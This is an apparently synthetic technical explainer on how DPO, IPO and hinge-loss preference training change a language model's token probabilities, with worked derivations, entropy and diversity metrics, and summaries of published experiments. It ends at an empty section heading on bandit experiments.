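# DPO, IPO and hinge-loss preference training: how regularisation changes a language model's token probabilities

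## Token probabilities, preference pairs and how spread is measured

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then usually train it further on judgements about which of two answers is better. The older way to use these judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a separate reward model to the judgements and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct methods skip both steps and train the language model on the judged pairs. The best known is Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO). Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) and hinge-loss methods such as SLiC-HF (Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback) use the same kind of data but a different loss, which is the number minimised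 during training. The methods also differ in how they keep the model close to its starting point.

How does each of these methods change the way a model spreads probability over possible tokens? How much of the change comes from the shape of the loss, how much from regularisation towards the starting model, and how much from the arithmetic of token probabilities, which is the same for all three?

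### From scores to probabilities

At each position in a text the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Take a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by the total of 11.11 gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Since the probabilities have to sum to one, none of them can move alone. If training lowers the third logit from 0 to −2, the third probability drops to 0.01 and the other two rise to 0.72 and 0.27, although their logits are the same as before. They also keep their ratio to each other, so most of the freed probability goes to the token that already had the most. (In a real network the logits share parameters, and a training step moves many of them at once.)

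The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Such products are minute, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For a prompt x and a response y:

log π(y|x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here π is the policy, meaning the model being trained. Logarithms are natural, measured in nats, except where bits are mentioned.

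Suppose a response has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.61. Its summed log-probability is −100. A 100-token response with the same average has a sum of −50, which makes it e^50 times more probable. *SimPO* (2024) proposes a preference method based on the average, arguing that if the sum is used and the preferred answer is longer, training has to inflate the probability of long text to get that answer ahead.

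Whether log-probabilities are summed or averaged also changes what a given margin means. Between two 200-token responses, a gap of 1 in summed log-probability is only 0.005 nats per token, 1/200 of a gap of 1 in averaged log-probability. Anyone who switches from sums to averages therefore has to rescale the strength setting β. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) multiplies a β of 0.05 by the median response length in the training data, which would give 10 for a median of 200 tokens.

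*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) contains the main experiment on entropy under all three losses. The models were trained with summed token log-probabilities for DPO and IPO, but with averages for the hinge loss because averages worked better there. The paper reports averages for all three.

### Preference pairs and margins

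A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with a label for which is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) denotes the chosen response y_w and the rejected one y_l. Training usually starts from a model already fine-tuned on good examples. One copy of this model stays frozen as the reference model, π_ref, while training updates another copy, the policy.

The raw margin is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, under the policy. The reference-adjusted margin, ρ, subtracts the same quantity under the reference model:

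ρ = [log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)] − [log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)]

At the start of training, ρ is zero for every pair, even when the two responses differ greatly in length. ρ can also be read as the change in the chosen response's log-probability minus the change in the rejected response's, which is how *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) groups the terms.

The table below gives summed log-probabilities for one pair, first under the reference model and then under two policies that training might produce.

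| | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −100 | −95 | −104 |
| Rejected response | −96 | −101 | −110 |
| Raw margin | −4 | 6 | 6 |
| Reference-adjusted margin ρ | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Both policies have reversed the order of the two responses and have a ρ of 10. The chosen response has become more likely under policy A but about 55 times (e^4) less likely under policy B, where the margin has grown only because the rejected response's probability fell further. A loss that depends on ρ alone has the same value for both policies. The probability that the pair lost under policy B has gone to other responses, about which the pair contains no information.

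The pattern in policy B also occurs in practice. Rafailov and colleagues describe the DPO update as raising the likelihood of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one, but the loss depends only on the margin between them. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which accompanies a widely used training library, notes that in practice the margin typically widens because the rejected response becomes less likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) observes that direct methods can lower the total likelihood of the responses in the preference data, including the chosen ones. Researchers call the drop in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement. It is easy to miss on a plot of per-token averages. If the chosen response has 200 tokens, its fall in log-probability from −100 to −104 lowers the average only from −0.50 to −0.52.

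### Distance from the reference model

The margins describe two responses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence describes how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference model. It is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, taken over responses that the policy itself generates:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π} [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose a single position has two possible tokens, to which the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and the policy assigns 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the policy from the reference model is then 0.9 ln(1.8) + 0.1 ln(0.2), or 0.37 nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.51 nats, so the order matters.

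In RLHF, a penalty on this quantity keeps the policy near the region where the reward model is accurate. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty also preserves diversity and prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. This claim about spread needs testing.

KL divergence and ρ use the same log-ratios but evaluate them on different text. KL divergence mostly reflects changes in text that the policy produces often. The policy will almost never sample a response with a log-probability of −104, so that response's log-ratio can change a lot with almost no effect on the KL divergence. A large ρ on the training pairs is therefore weak evidence by itself of a large KL divergence.

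### Entropy, top-k entropy and top-k mass

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. In bits it is

H(p) = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

Entropy (H) is zero when one token has all the probability. *Distribution Prompting* (2025) derives its maximum, which is log₂ n bits for n tokens and occurs when all are equally likely. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2 bits, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can reach 16.6 bits. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy, which is easier to picture.

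Researchers often compute entropy over only the k most probable tokens (top-k entropy). Shi and colleagues use k = 10 and pair this entropy with the top-k mass, the total probability of those k tokens. Top-k entropy and top-k mass can move in opposite directions. In the example below, k is 3 and the remaining probability is spread evenly over 10,000 other tokens.

| | Three likeliest tokens | Top-3 mass | Top-3 entropy, rescaled (bits) | Top-3 entropy, not rescaled (bits) | Entropy over all tokens (bits) |
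|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1.7 |
| Middle | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.57 | 1.49 | 5.3 |
| Late | 0.15, 0.125, 0.10 | 0.375 | 1.57 | 1.12 | 9.8 |

From early to middle, top-3 entropy doubles while top-3 mass falls from 0.95 to 0.75. The probabilities of the top three tokens have become more equal, and a quarter of the total probability now lies outside them.

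The step from middle to late shows why rescaling matters. All three leading tokens lose half their probability. Dividing their probabilities by their total, so that they sum to one, keeps the entropy at 1.57. With the raw probabilities, the formula's result drops to 1.12, which a reader could mistake for concentration on fewer tokens when the distribution as a whole has become much flatter. In general, the raw sum equals M·H − M log₂ M, where M is the top-k mass and H is the rescaled entropy, so it mixes two quantities that should be measured separately.

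Shi and colleagues don't state outright whether they rescale the ten probabilities. They describe them as a distribution, and a footnote gives a uniform distribution an entropy of 1, both of which suggest that they do. With base-2 logarithms, however, their formula gives ten equally likely tokens an entropy of 3.32 bits, so they may also have divided by that maximum. Dividing would change the scale of their entropy curves but not the direction. A lack of rescaling could change the direction, so a fall in the curves is safest to read as concentration where the top-10 mass held steady.

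*LP-SFT* (2026), on supervised fine-tuning, and *HALT* (2026), on detecting false statements from log-probabilities, both explicitly rescale the top-k probabilities. *HALT* justifies this by reporting that the top 20 tokens held between 95 and 99.7 per cent of the probability across 12 language models, so little was lost by ignoring the rest. This supports rescaling for ordinary models, but the justification fails if training moves probability out of the top k.

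Rescaling also causes a problem in distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) points out that rescaling over the top k tokens gives the student no signal about how much total probability those tokens should have. Adding one category for the combined probability of all other tokens restores that signal.

### Variety across whole outputs

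Entropy is measured at a single position in a text and can be high when variety across whole outputs is low, or the reverse. If a model gives "Sure" and "Certainly" equal probability as the first word and then continues identically after either, it has one bit of entropy at that position but almost no variety in its answers. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one token at every position has almost no entropy anywhere, yet its answers to a hundred different prompts may share few phrases.

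Researchers usually measure variety in wording by counting distinct n-grams, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) introduced this measure for dialogue systems that kept producing stock replies such as "I don't know". The original score is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number of tokens generated. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so it scores 0.8 for n = 1.

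This score falls as texts get longer, since every extra word raises the total but only a new word raises the count. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, replace the denominator with the number of different tokens one would expect from C uniform random draws out of a vocabulary of size V:

EAD = N / (V [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

N is the number of different tokens observed, and EAD stands for expectation-adjusted distinct. With a vocabulary of 30,522 and 100,000 generated tokens, the denominator is about 29,400 instead of 100,000. Across ten dialogue methods, the correlation with human ratings rose modestly, from 0.67 to 0.70 on one dataset and from 0.56 to 0.60 on another.

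Shi and colleagues average the adjusted score over n from 1 to 5, across responses to different prompts. For variety among responses to the same prompt, they use top-10 entropy as a proxy, which takes less computation than generating and comparing many responses. The proxy is rough, as the "Sure" and "Certainly" case illustrates.

The n-gram count also depends on the sampling settings. Shi and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.5, which sharpens the distribution by dividing the logits by 0.5 before the softmax. They then sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 75 per cent of the probability. Much of the tail that shows up in top-10 mass would never be sampled under those settings.

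Varied wording also does not guarantee varied meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of Olmo 3, an openly released 7-billion-parameter model, before and after several stages of further training that included DPO. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on tasks that included story-writing. For the version trained to reason step by step, the adjusted n-gram score on that task rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between stories, calculated from sentence embeddings, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

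## DPO: a logistic loss with the KL penalty built into its derivation

In RLHF, developers want responses that earn a high reward from a policy that stays close to the reference model. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, the aim is to maximise

E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The setting β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the reference model. Developers most often use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as the reinforcement-learning algorithm for maximising this penalised reward. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by solving the same problem analytically.

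### From the penalised objective to the loss

The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so both terms fit under one average:

E_{y∼π}[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Now take the reference model, multiply the probability of each response by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the results sum to one:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

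Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this new distribution:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this expression for r into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on the policy π, and it reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy.

The table below works this out for a prompt with three possible responses.

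| | Response A | Response B | Response C | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | |
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 1.35 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.57 |
| Optimum, β = 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

When β is 1, the rewards barely affect the optimum. At 0.1, the optimum is more even than the reference model, because the reference model puts the least probability on the best response. At 0.02, almost all the probability is on response C. The KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference distribution, not towards high entropy, so the optimum can be more or less even than the reference, depending on which responses have high rewards and how small β is.

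The formula for the reward has one awkward part. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1000 responses of 200 tokens, so nobody can compute it. Preference data remove the need to. The Bradley–Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952, assumes that people prefer y_1 to y_2 with probability

P(y_1 ≻ y_2 | x) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

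Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference between the rewards counts. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What is left is β times the reference-adjusted margin ρ, here under the optimal policy:

P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ(βρ)

The last step is to put the policy in training where the optimal policy stood, and to look for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable. That amounts to minimising, on average over the pairs,

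L_DPO = −log σ(βρ)

This is the ordinary logistic loss for a classifier that predicts which of two responses people preferred. The classifier's score for a response is β log(π/π_ref), which is why the paper's subtitle calls a language model secretly a reward model.

Cancelling Z(x) is harmless because adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every reward changes neither the Bradley–Terry preferences nor the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, up to such a shift, any reward function can be written as β log(π/π_ref), provided the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability.

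The DPO optimum can favour a response far more strongly than annotators do. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) models annotators as choosing between two responses in proportion to their probabilities under an underlying distribution p*, which is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model. The DPO optimum is then proportional to π_ref · (p*)^(1/β). If annotators favour one response over another by 2 to 1 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, and the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds between the two by 2^10, or 1,024. The trained model then almost always favours the preferred response over the other, unless the reference model leaned strongly the other way.

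### A push that weakens but never stops

Differentiating the loss with respect to the model's parameters gives

∇L_DPO = −βσ(−βρ) [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

The bracketed term gives the direction that widens the margin. The factor in front, βσ(−βρ), scales the update from each pair. With β = 0.1, it behaves as follows.

| ρ | Loss | σ(−βρ) | Weight βσ(−βρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
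| 10 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.027 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

At ρ = 50, the probability ratio of the chosen response to the rejected one has grown by a factor of e^50, and the loss still pushes that ratio up, at a little over 1 per cent of its starting strength.

Disagreement among annotators would stop the margin ρ from growing indefinitely. Suppose a share p of them prefers y_1 to y_2 and the data record all their votes. The average push towards y_1 is then β(p − σ(βρ)), which reaches zero when σ(βρ) = p. For p = 0.75 and β = 0.1, that happens at a margin of about 11. But many preference datasets hold a single label for each pair, and for such a pair taken alone, no finite margin minimises the loss. "A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" introduces IPO to address this problem, and argues that DPO ignores its KL penalty when preferences are deterministic.

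The declining weight is still useful because it limits how much a pair contributes to the next update once the model separates its responses well. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without this weight. On a summarisation task, the resulting model produced long strings of the word "when", which they attribute to the unconstrained pressure to make rejected responses less likely.

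### What β controls

The coefficient β weights the KL penalty in the derivation, and in the loss it determines how large a margin corresponds to a given strength of preference. The optimal margin is the reward gap divided by β, so halving β doubles the margin. This is the basis for the usual advice that a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model.

β also multiplies the gradient, however, and a smaller β therefore makes each update weaker. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured the consequence on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. At a fixed learning rate, the smallest β (0.0005) left the policy almost where it started. KL divergence from the reference model peaked at 0.83 nats per token for β = 0.002 and was back down to 0.54 for β = 0.01. A simple model accounts for the hump. If training effectively stops once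 the weight βσ(−βρ) falls below some tolerance ε, the final margin is

ρ = (1/β) log(β/ε − 1)

This is zero when β is 2ε, since the push is then too weak from the outset, and greatest when β is about 4.6ε.

These runs used plain gradient descent, which makes the effect easy to see. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW rescale the gradients, which hides much of the effect until β is very small. The original DPO experiments used a default β of 0.1, and 0.5 for summarisation. Both values are well above the β at the peak in Kruzhilov's runs, and in that range raising β does keep the policy closer to the reference model.

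The two roles of β also make loss curves hard to compare. The loss depends only on the product βρ, so a loss of 0.31 means a margin of 10 at β = 0.1 and 100 at β = 0.01. Kruzhilov found runs that had nearly identical loss curves but KL divergences that differed several-fold.

### Where the KL penalty is

An RLHF run applies the KL penalty explicitly, by subtracting β log(π/π_ref) from the reward for each response that the policy generates. A DPO run generates no responses. The code published by Rafailov and colleagues computes ρ for each pair, multiplies it by β and applies the logistic loss. It contains no KL term, although a comment in it describes β as the strength of the KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) calls the constraint implicit because it enters only through the reference model.

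The DPO loss compares the policy with the reference model only on the responses in the dataset, where the reference model sets the baseline for each margin. Whether the policy stays close to the reference model on other responses depends on how the network generalises from the training pairs and on whether the conditions behind the derivation hold.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled task, a GPT-2-large model had to continue the opening words of film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six pairs. They then did 22 training runs with different methods and settings, including β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO. Every 100 steps, they recorded the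 average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even compared with a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. Since DPO and PPO have the same objective in theory, the gap reflects how well each one optimises it.

The summarisation experiment used Reddit posts and a 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model, with GPT-4 comparing each summary to one written by a person. DPO won about 61 per cent of these comparisons and PPO 57 per cent, both at a sampling temperature of 0. When people compared the two directly, they chose the DPO summary 58 per cent of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO won 36 per cent of comparisons against the reference summaries and PPO 26 per cent.

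DPO's win rate on the Reddit posts also fell less as the temperature rose. A more concentrated distribution could explain this, because sampling at temperature 1 would then almost always pick the most likely tokens. The experiments measured reward, KL divergence and win rates but not entropy, so they don't show whether DPO's distribution was more concentrated.

The dialogue task used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses beat the chosen responses in the dataset. It matched or exceeded best-of-128, a compute-heavy method that samples 128 responses and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. The comparison with PPO is weak because the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the base model at any temperature. They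 used best-of-128 as a stand-in for PPO instead.

In the dialogue runs, the win rate dipped slightly late in training. *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* asks whether this was reward over-optimisation, in which a policy keeps improving on its training measure while its real quality stalls or falls. The answer was not obvious because DPO has no separate reward model to exploit.

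Two of them returned to the question a year later in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024). The team trained Pythia models of three sizes on the Reddit data with seven values of β. Win rates first rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With a small β, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse while the policy kept drifting from the reference model. This shows that DPO models do over-optimise early in training, but it doesn't prove what caused the original dip.

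### When the equivalence holds

The DPO loss and the KL-penalised objective share a solution only under conditions that a real training run may not meet. One condition is that the preferences come from a single reward function. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two annotators, one who liked iced coffee and one who liked hot coffee, and pooled their votes without recording who had cast them. A model fitted directly to the pooled votes, as if they came from one annotator, learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator liked. This change in the spread of probability comes from the preference model, so it would occur even with perfect optimisation.

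The derivation also assumes that training finds the global optimum among all possible distributions. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are prompts and responses, so it can't represent every distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows with a small example that this can matter even with unlimited, noise-free data. Responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so A's probability can rise only if B's falls. The policy starts at θ = 0, where all three responses are equally likely and the average reward is 2.

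Suppose the data compare only A with C, and β is 1. People prefer A, and DPO fits their preferences exactly at θ = 1. The probabilities are then 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so the best response has a probability of only 0.09, and the average reward has dropped to 1.85. The KL-penalised objective would have made θ negative, because only a negative θ raises the average reward above 2. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, the data include all three comparisons, but those between A and C outnumber the others, and the result is the same. The policy that DPO learns can therefore depend on which pairs people compared.

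Even a fully flexible policy needs data that cover the possible responses. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues give the case of three responses and two votes, one for y_1 over y_2 and one for y_2 over y_1. If the reference model gives y_1 and y_2 equal probability, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the policy does too. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for y_1, y_2 and y_3 therefore give the same loss as 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, because the loss does not depend on the total probability of y_1 and y_2. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) proves more generally that every policy that solves the reinforcement-learning problem for a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the loss do not solve that problem.

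*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) examines how much coverage DPO needs when its pairs are drawn from the reference model. The condition is that no policy under consideration gives any response more than a fixed multiple of its reference probability. DPO's shortfall on the KL-penalised objective then shrinks as its fit to the rewards improves. Without this condition, a policy can fit the rewards well on the reference model's samples and still have an unlimited KL divergence.

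A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so the KL divergence stays finite in real models, but it can be very large. If the policy assigns a probability of 0.2 to a response to which the reference model assigns e^(−100), that response alone contributes almost 20 nats. RLHF limits this by applying the penalty to whatever the policy generates. If the reward model's scores are bounded, the KL divergence at the optimum is bounded too.

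The source of the pairs matters for the same reason. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that DPO's convergence depends on which model generated the responses, and questions whether a fixed dataset can cover enough of them for the strongest models. In the original DPO experiments, the summarisation pairs came from a different model trained similarly to the one being tuned, and the dialogue pairs came from an unknown model. Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned the dialogue model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch between it and the unknown model.

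*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes the further condition that the reference model must not favour the rejected response too strongly. Suppose the reference model's raw margin is −4 and the reward gap implies a ρ of 2. The optimal policy then has a raw margin of −2 and still favours the response that people liked less. This can happen, so a falling DPO loss doesn't guarantee that the chosen response has become more likely than the rejected one. But the KL-penalised objective has the same optimum, so it is hard to see why the two methods would differ here. The derivation uses only the reward gap and holds whatever the sign of the raw margin. DPO does overshoot a ρ of 2 if each pair has a single label, but that happens with any reference model.

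Song and colleagues also trained Pythia models on the Reddit summaries with DPO alone and with DPO plus an explicit KL penalty, computed on responses sampled from the policy during training. The extra penalty cut the KL divergence from 44.9 to 27.1 nats in a model with 1.4 billion parameters and from 69.0 to 49.0 in one with 2.8 billion. Win rates also rose, from 42 to 46 per cent in the smaller model and from 44 to 51 per cent in the larger, so at least part of the policy's divergence from the reference model under DPO alone did not improve quality.

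## IPO: a squared loss that aims for a fixed margin

For a pair with a single label, no finite margin minimises the DPO loss. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) traced this to how the Bradley–Terry model turns preferences into rewards, and proposed Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) as a remedy. The IPO loss uses the same pairs and reference-adjusted margin ρ as DPO, but its minimum is at a margin that developers set in advance.

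### When one response always wins

Suppose everybody prefers y_1 to y_2. The Bradley–Terry probability σ(r(y_1) − r(y_2)) equals 1 only if the reward gap is infinite. At the DPO optimum, the margin is the reward gap divided by β, so it is also infinite for any finite β. The optimal policy therefore gives y_2 zero probability, however likely y_2 was under the reference model.

A preference dataset can easily make people look unanimous when they rarely are. If 80 per cent of people prefer y_1, three annotators will all choose it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). With a single annotator, the observed preference is always 0 or 100 per cent. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note that the vast majority of preference datasets either use one rater or publish only the aggregated verdict. They also warn against treating one person's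 preference as certain, since a single label is a poor estimate of how many people would agree. The DPO loss is the same whether a label records a certain preference or one person's choice.

Sharing parameters across prompts reduces the problem somewhat in neural networks, because conflicting labels on similar pairs partly cancel out. How much this helps depends on how many similar pairs the dataset contains. Azar and colleagues expect overfitting to be a particular danger for language models, where the number of possible prompts and responses is enormous.

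Standard RLHF can also produce infinite rewards in principle. Azar and colleagues argue that it avoids them in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits the labels. For example, if the fitted reward gap for a pair is 3, the optimal margin is 30 at β = 0.1 and 3 at β = 1, so β still controls the distance from the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, though stopping training early can provide some of it.

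### Replacing log-odds with probabilities

Azar and colleagues describe RLHF, DPO and IPO as members of one family, Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO). For each prompt, the aim is to maximise

E_{y∼π, y′∼μ}[Ψ(p*(y ≻ y′))] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here p*(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′, and μ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. The setting τ has the same role as β in DPO. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function.

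Choosing the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), gives the same optimum as RLHF and DPO when the Bradley–Terry model holds. This is because the log-odds of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) is r(y) − r(y′), and averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant. IPO instead uses the identity, Ψ(q) = q.

| Preference probability q | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 | 6.91 | ∞ |
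| Identity | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1 |

With log-odds, an increase from 0.99 to 0.993 is worth as much as one from 0.5 to 0.6, and certainty is worth an infinite amount. Under the identity, the reward for a response is its average win rate against responses from μ, written p*(y ≻ μ), which cannot exceed 1. The optimal policy is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p*(y ≻ μ)/τ)

Two win rates can differ by at most 1, so the odds between two responses can change from their reference value by at most a factor of e^(1/τ). This factor is about 2.7 for τ = 1 and 22,000 for τ = 0.1, so the bound keeps the policy close to the reference model only if τ is large enough.

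IPO also doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can represent their preferences, but each response still has a win rate.

### From win rates to a loss on pairs

As in the DPO derivation, comparing two responses removes the normalising sum. At the optimum, every pair satisfies

ρ(y, y′) = [p*(y ≻ μ) − p*(y′ ≻ μ)] / τ

A policy could learn this by minimising the squared difference between the two sides, but the win rates are unknown. The dataset has only labels. Let I be 1 if the annotator preferred y and 0 if the annotator preferred y′. Azar and colleagues prove that one can put I in place of the difference in win rates and minimise

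E_{y,y′∼μ}[(ρ(y, y′) − I/τ)²]

The two losses differ only by a constant, even though the average of I for a given pair is p*(y ≻ y′), not the difference between two win rates. The substitution works on average over all pairs, provided that ρ is a quantity for y minus the same quantity for y′, and that y and y′ are independent draws from μ. A dataset that always pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's answer breaks the second condition.

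Each labelled pair can enter this loss in both orders. With the chosen response first, I is 1 and the loss is (ρ − 1/τ)². With the rejected response first, I is 0 and the margin changes sign, so the loss is ρ². The average of the two is

½[(ρ − 1/τ)² + ρ²] = (ρ − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²)

The last term doesn't depend on the policy. Dropping it leaves the IPO loss for one pair:

L_IPO = (ρ − 1/(2τ))²

### A push that reverses at the target

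The gradient of this loss is

∇L_IPO = 2(ρ − 1/(2τ)) [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

The gradient of the IPO loss with respect to the margin is proportional to the margin's distance from the target, 1/(2τ), so it falls to zero at the target. Gradient descent widens a margin that is below the target and narrows one that is above it, by lowering the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's. For τ = 0.1, the target is 5, and a pair with a margin of 10 is pushed back towards 5 as strongly as it was pushed away from 0 at the start of training. DPO would still be widening the margin at 10.

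Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, used an equivalent form in their code that shows the two forces separately:

−log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)) + τρ²

The first term pushes the responses apart with constant strength, while the second pulls the margin back towards zero more strongly as the margin grows.

This form equals the squared loss multiplied by τ, apart from a constant. Azar and colleagues include the factor τ in the 2024 conference version but omit it in their November 2023 preprint. The factor doesn't move the minimum, but it changes the magnitude of the initial gradient with respect to ρ from 1/τ, which is 100 for τ = 0.01, to 1 for every τ. As with β in DPO, adaptive optimisers cancel most of this difference.

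If annotators disagree about a pair and the data include all their votes, the margin that minimises the loss for that pair is (p − 0.5)/τ, where p is the share who prefer y_1. For p = 0.75 and τ = 0.1, this is 2.5. If the pair has only one label, IPO's target at the same τ is 5. This limits how far the label can move the policy, but the target is the same whether the preference was overwhelming or nearly even.

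As with DPO, ρ can reach its optimum without reversing the reference model's ranking. At τ = 0.2, for example, the target is 2.5, so a raw margin that starts at −4 stops at −1.5. Pairs that start with the wrong ranking are common. Chen and colleagues found that reference models rarely ranked responses accurately on common preference datasets. They also found that most models tuned with RLHF or DPO still gave the chosen response the higher probability less than 60 per cent of the time.

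### Two responses with a certain preference

The simplest example in Azar and colleagues' analysis has two responses. Everyone prefers y_1, and both the reference model and μ give each response a probability of 0.5. Against a random draw from μ, y_1 meets itself half the time, which counts as a win rate of 0.5, and beats y_2 the other half. Its overall win rate is 0.75, and that of y_2 is 0.25. The optimal margin is the difference divided by τ, or 0.5/τ, which gives

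π*(y_1) = σ(0.5/τ)

| | π*(y_1) | π*(y_2) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| IPO, τ = 10 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| IPO, τ = 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| DPO, any β | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Raising τ in IPO moves the optimum smoothly from a policy that always gives the same answer towards the reference model, whereas β in DPO only affects how quickly training approaches that single-answer policy. But at τ = 0.1, the IPO optimum has 94 per cent less entropy than the reference model, so replacing DPO with IPO preserves the spread of the model's answers only if τ is high enough.

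### The bandit experiments

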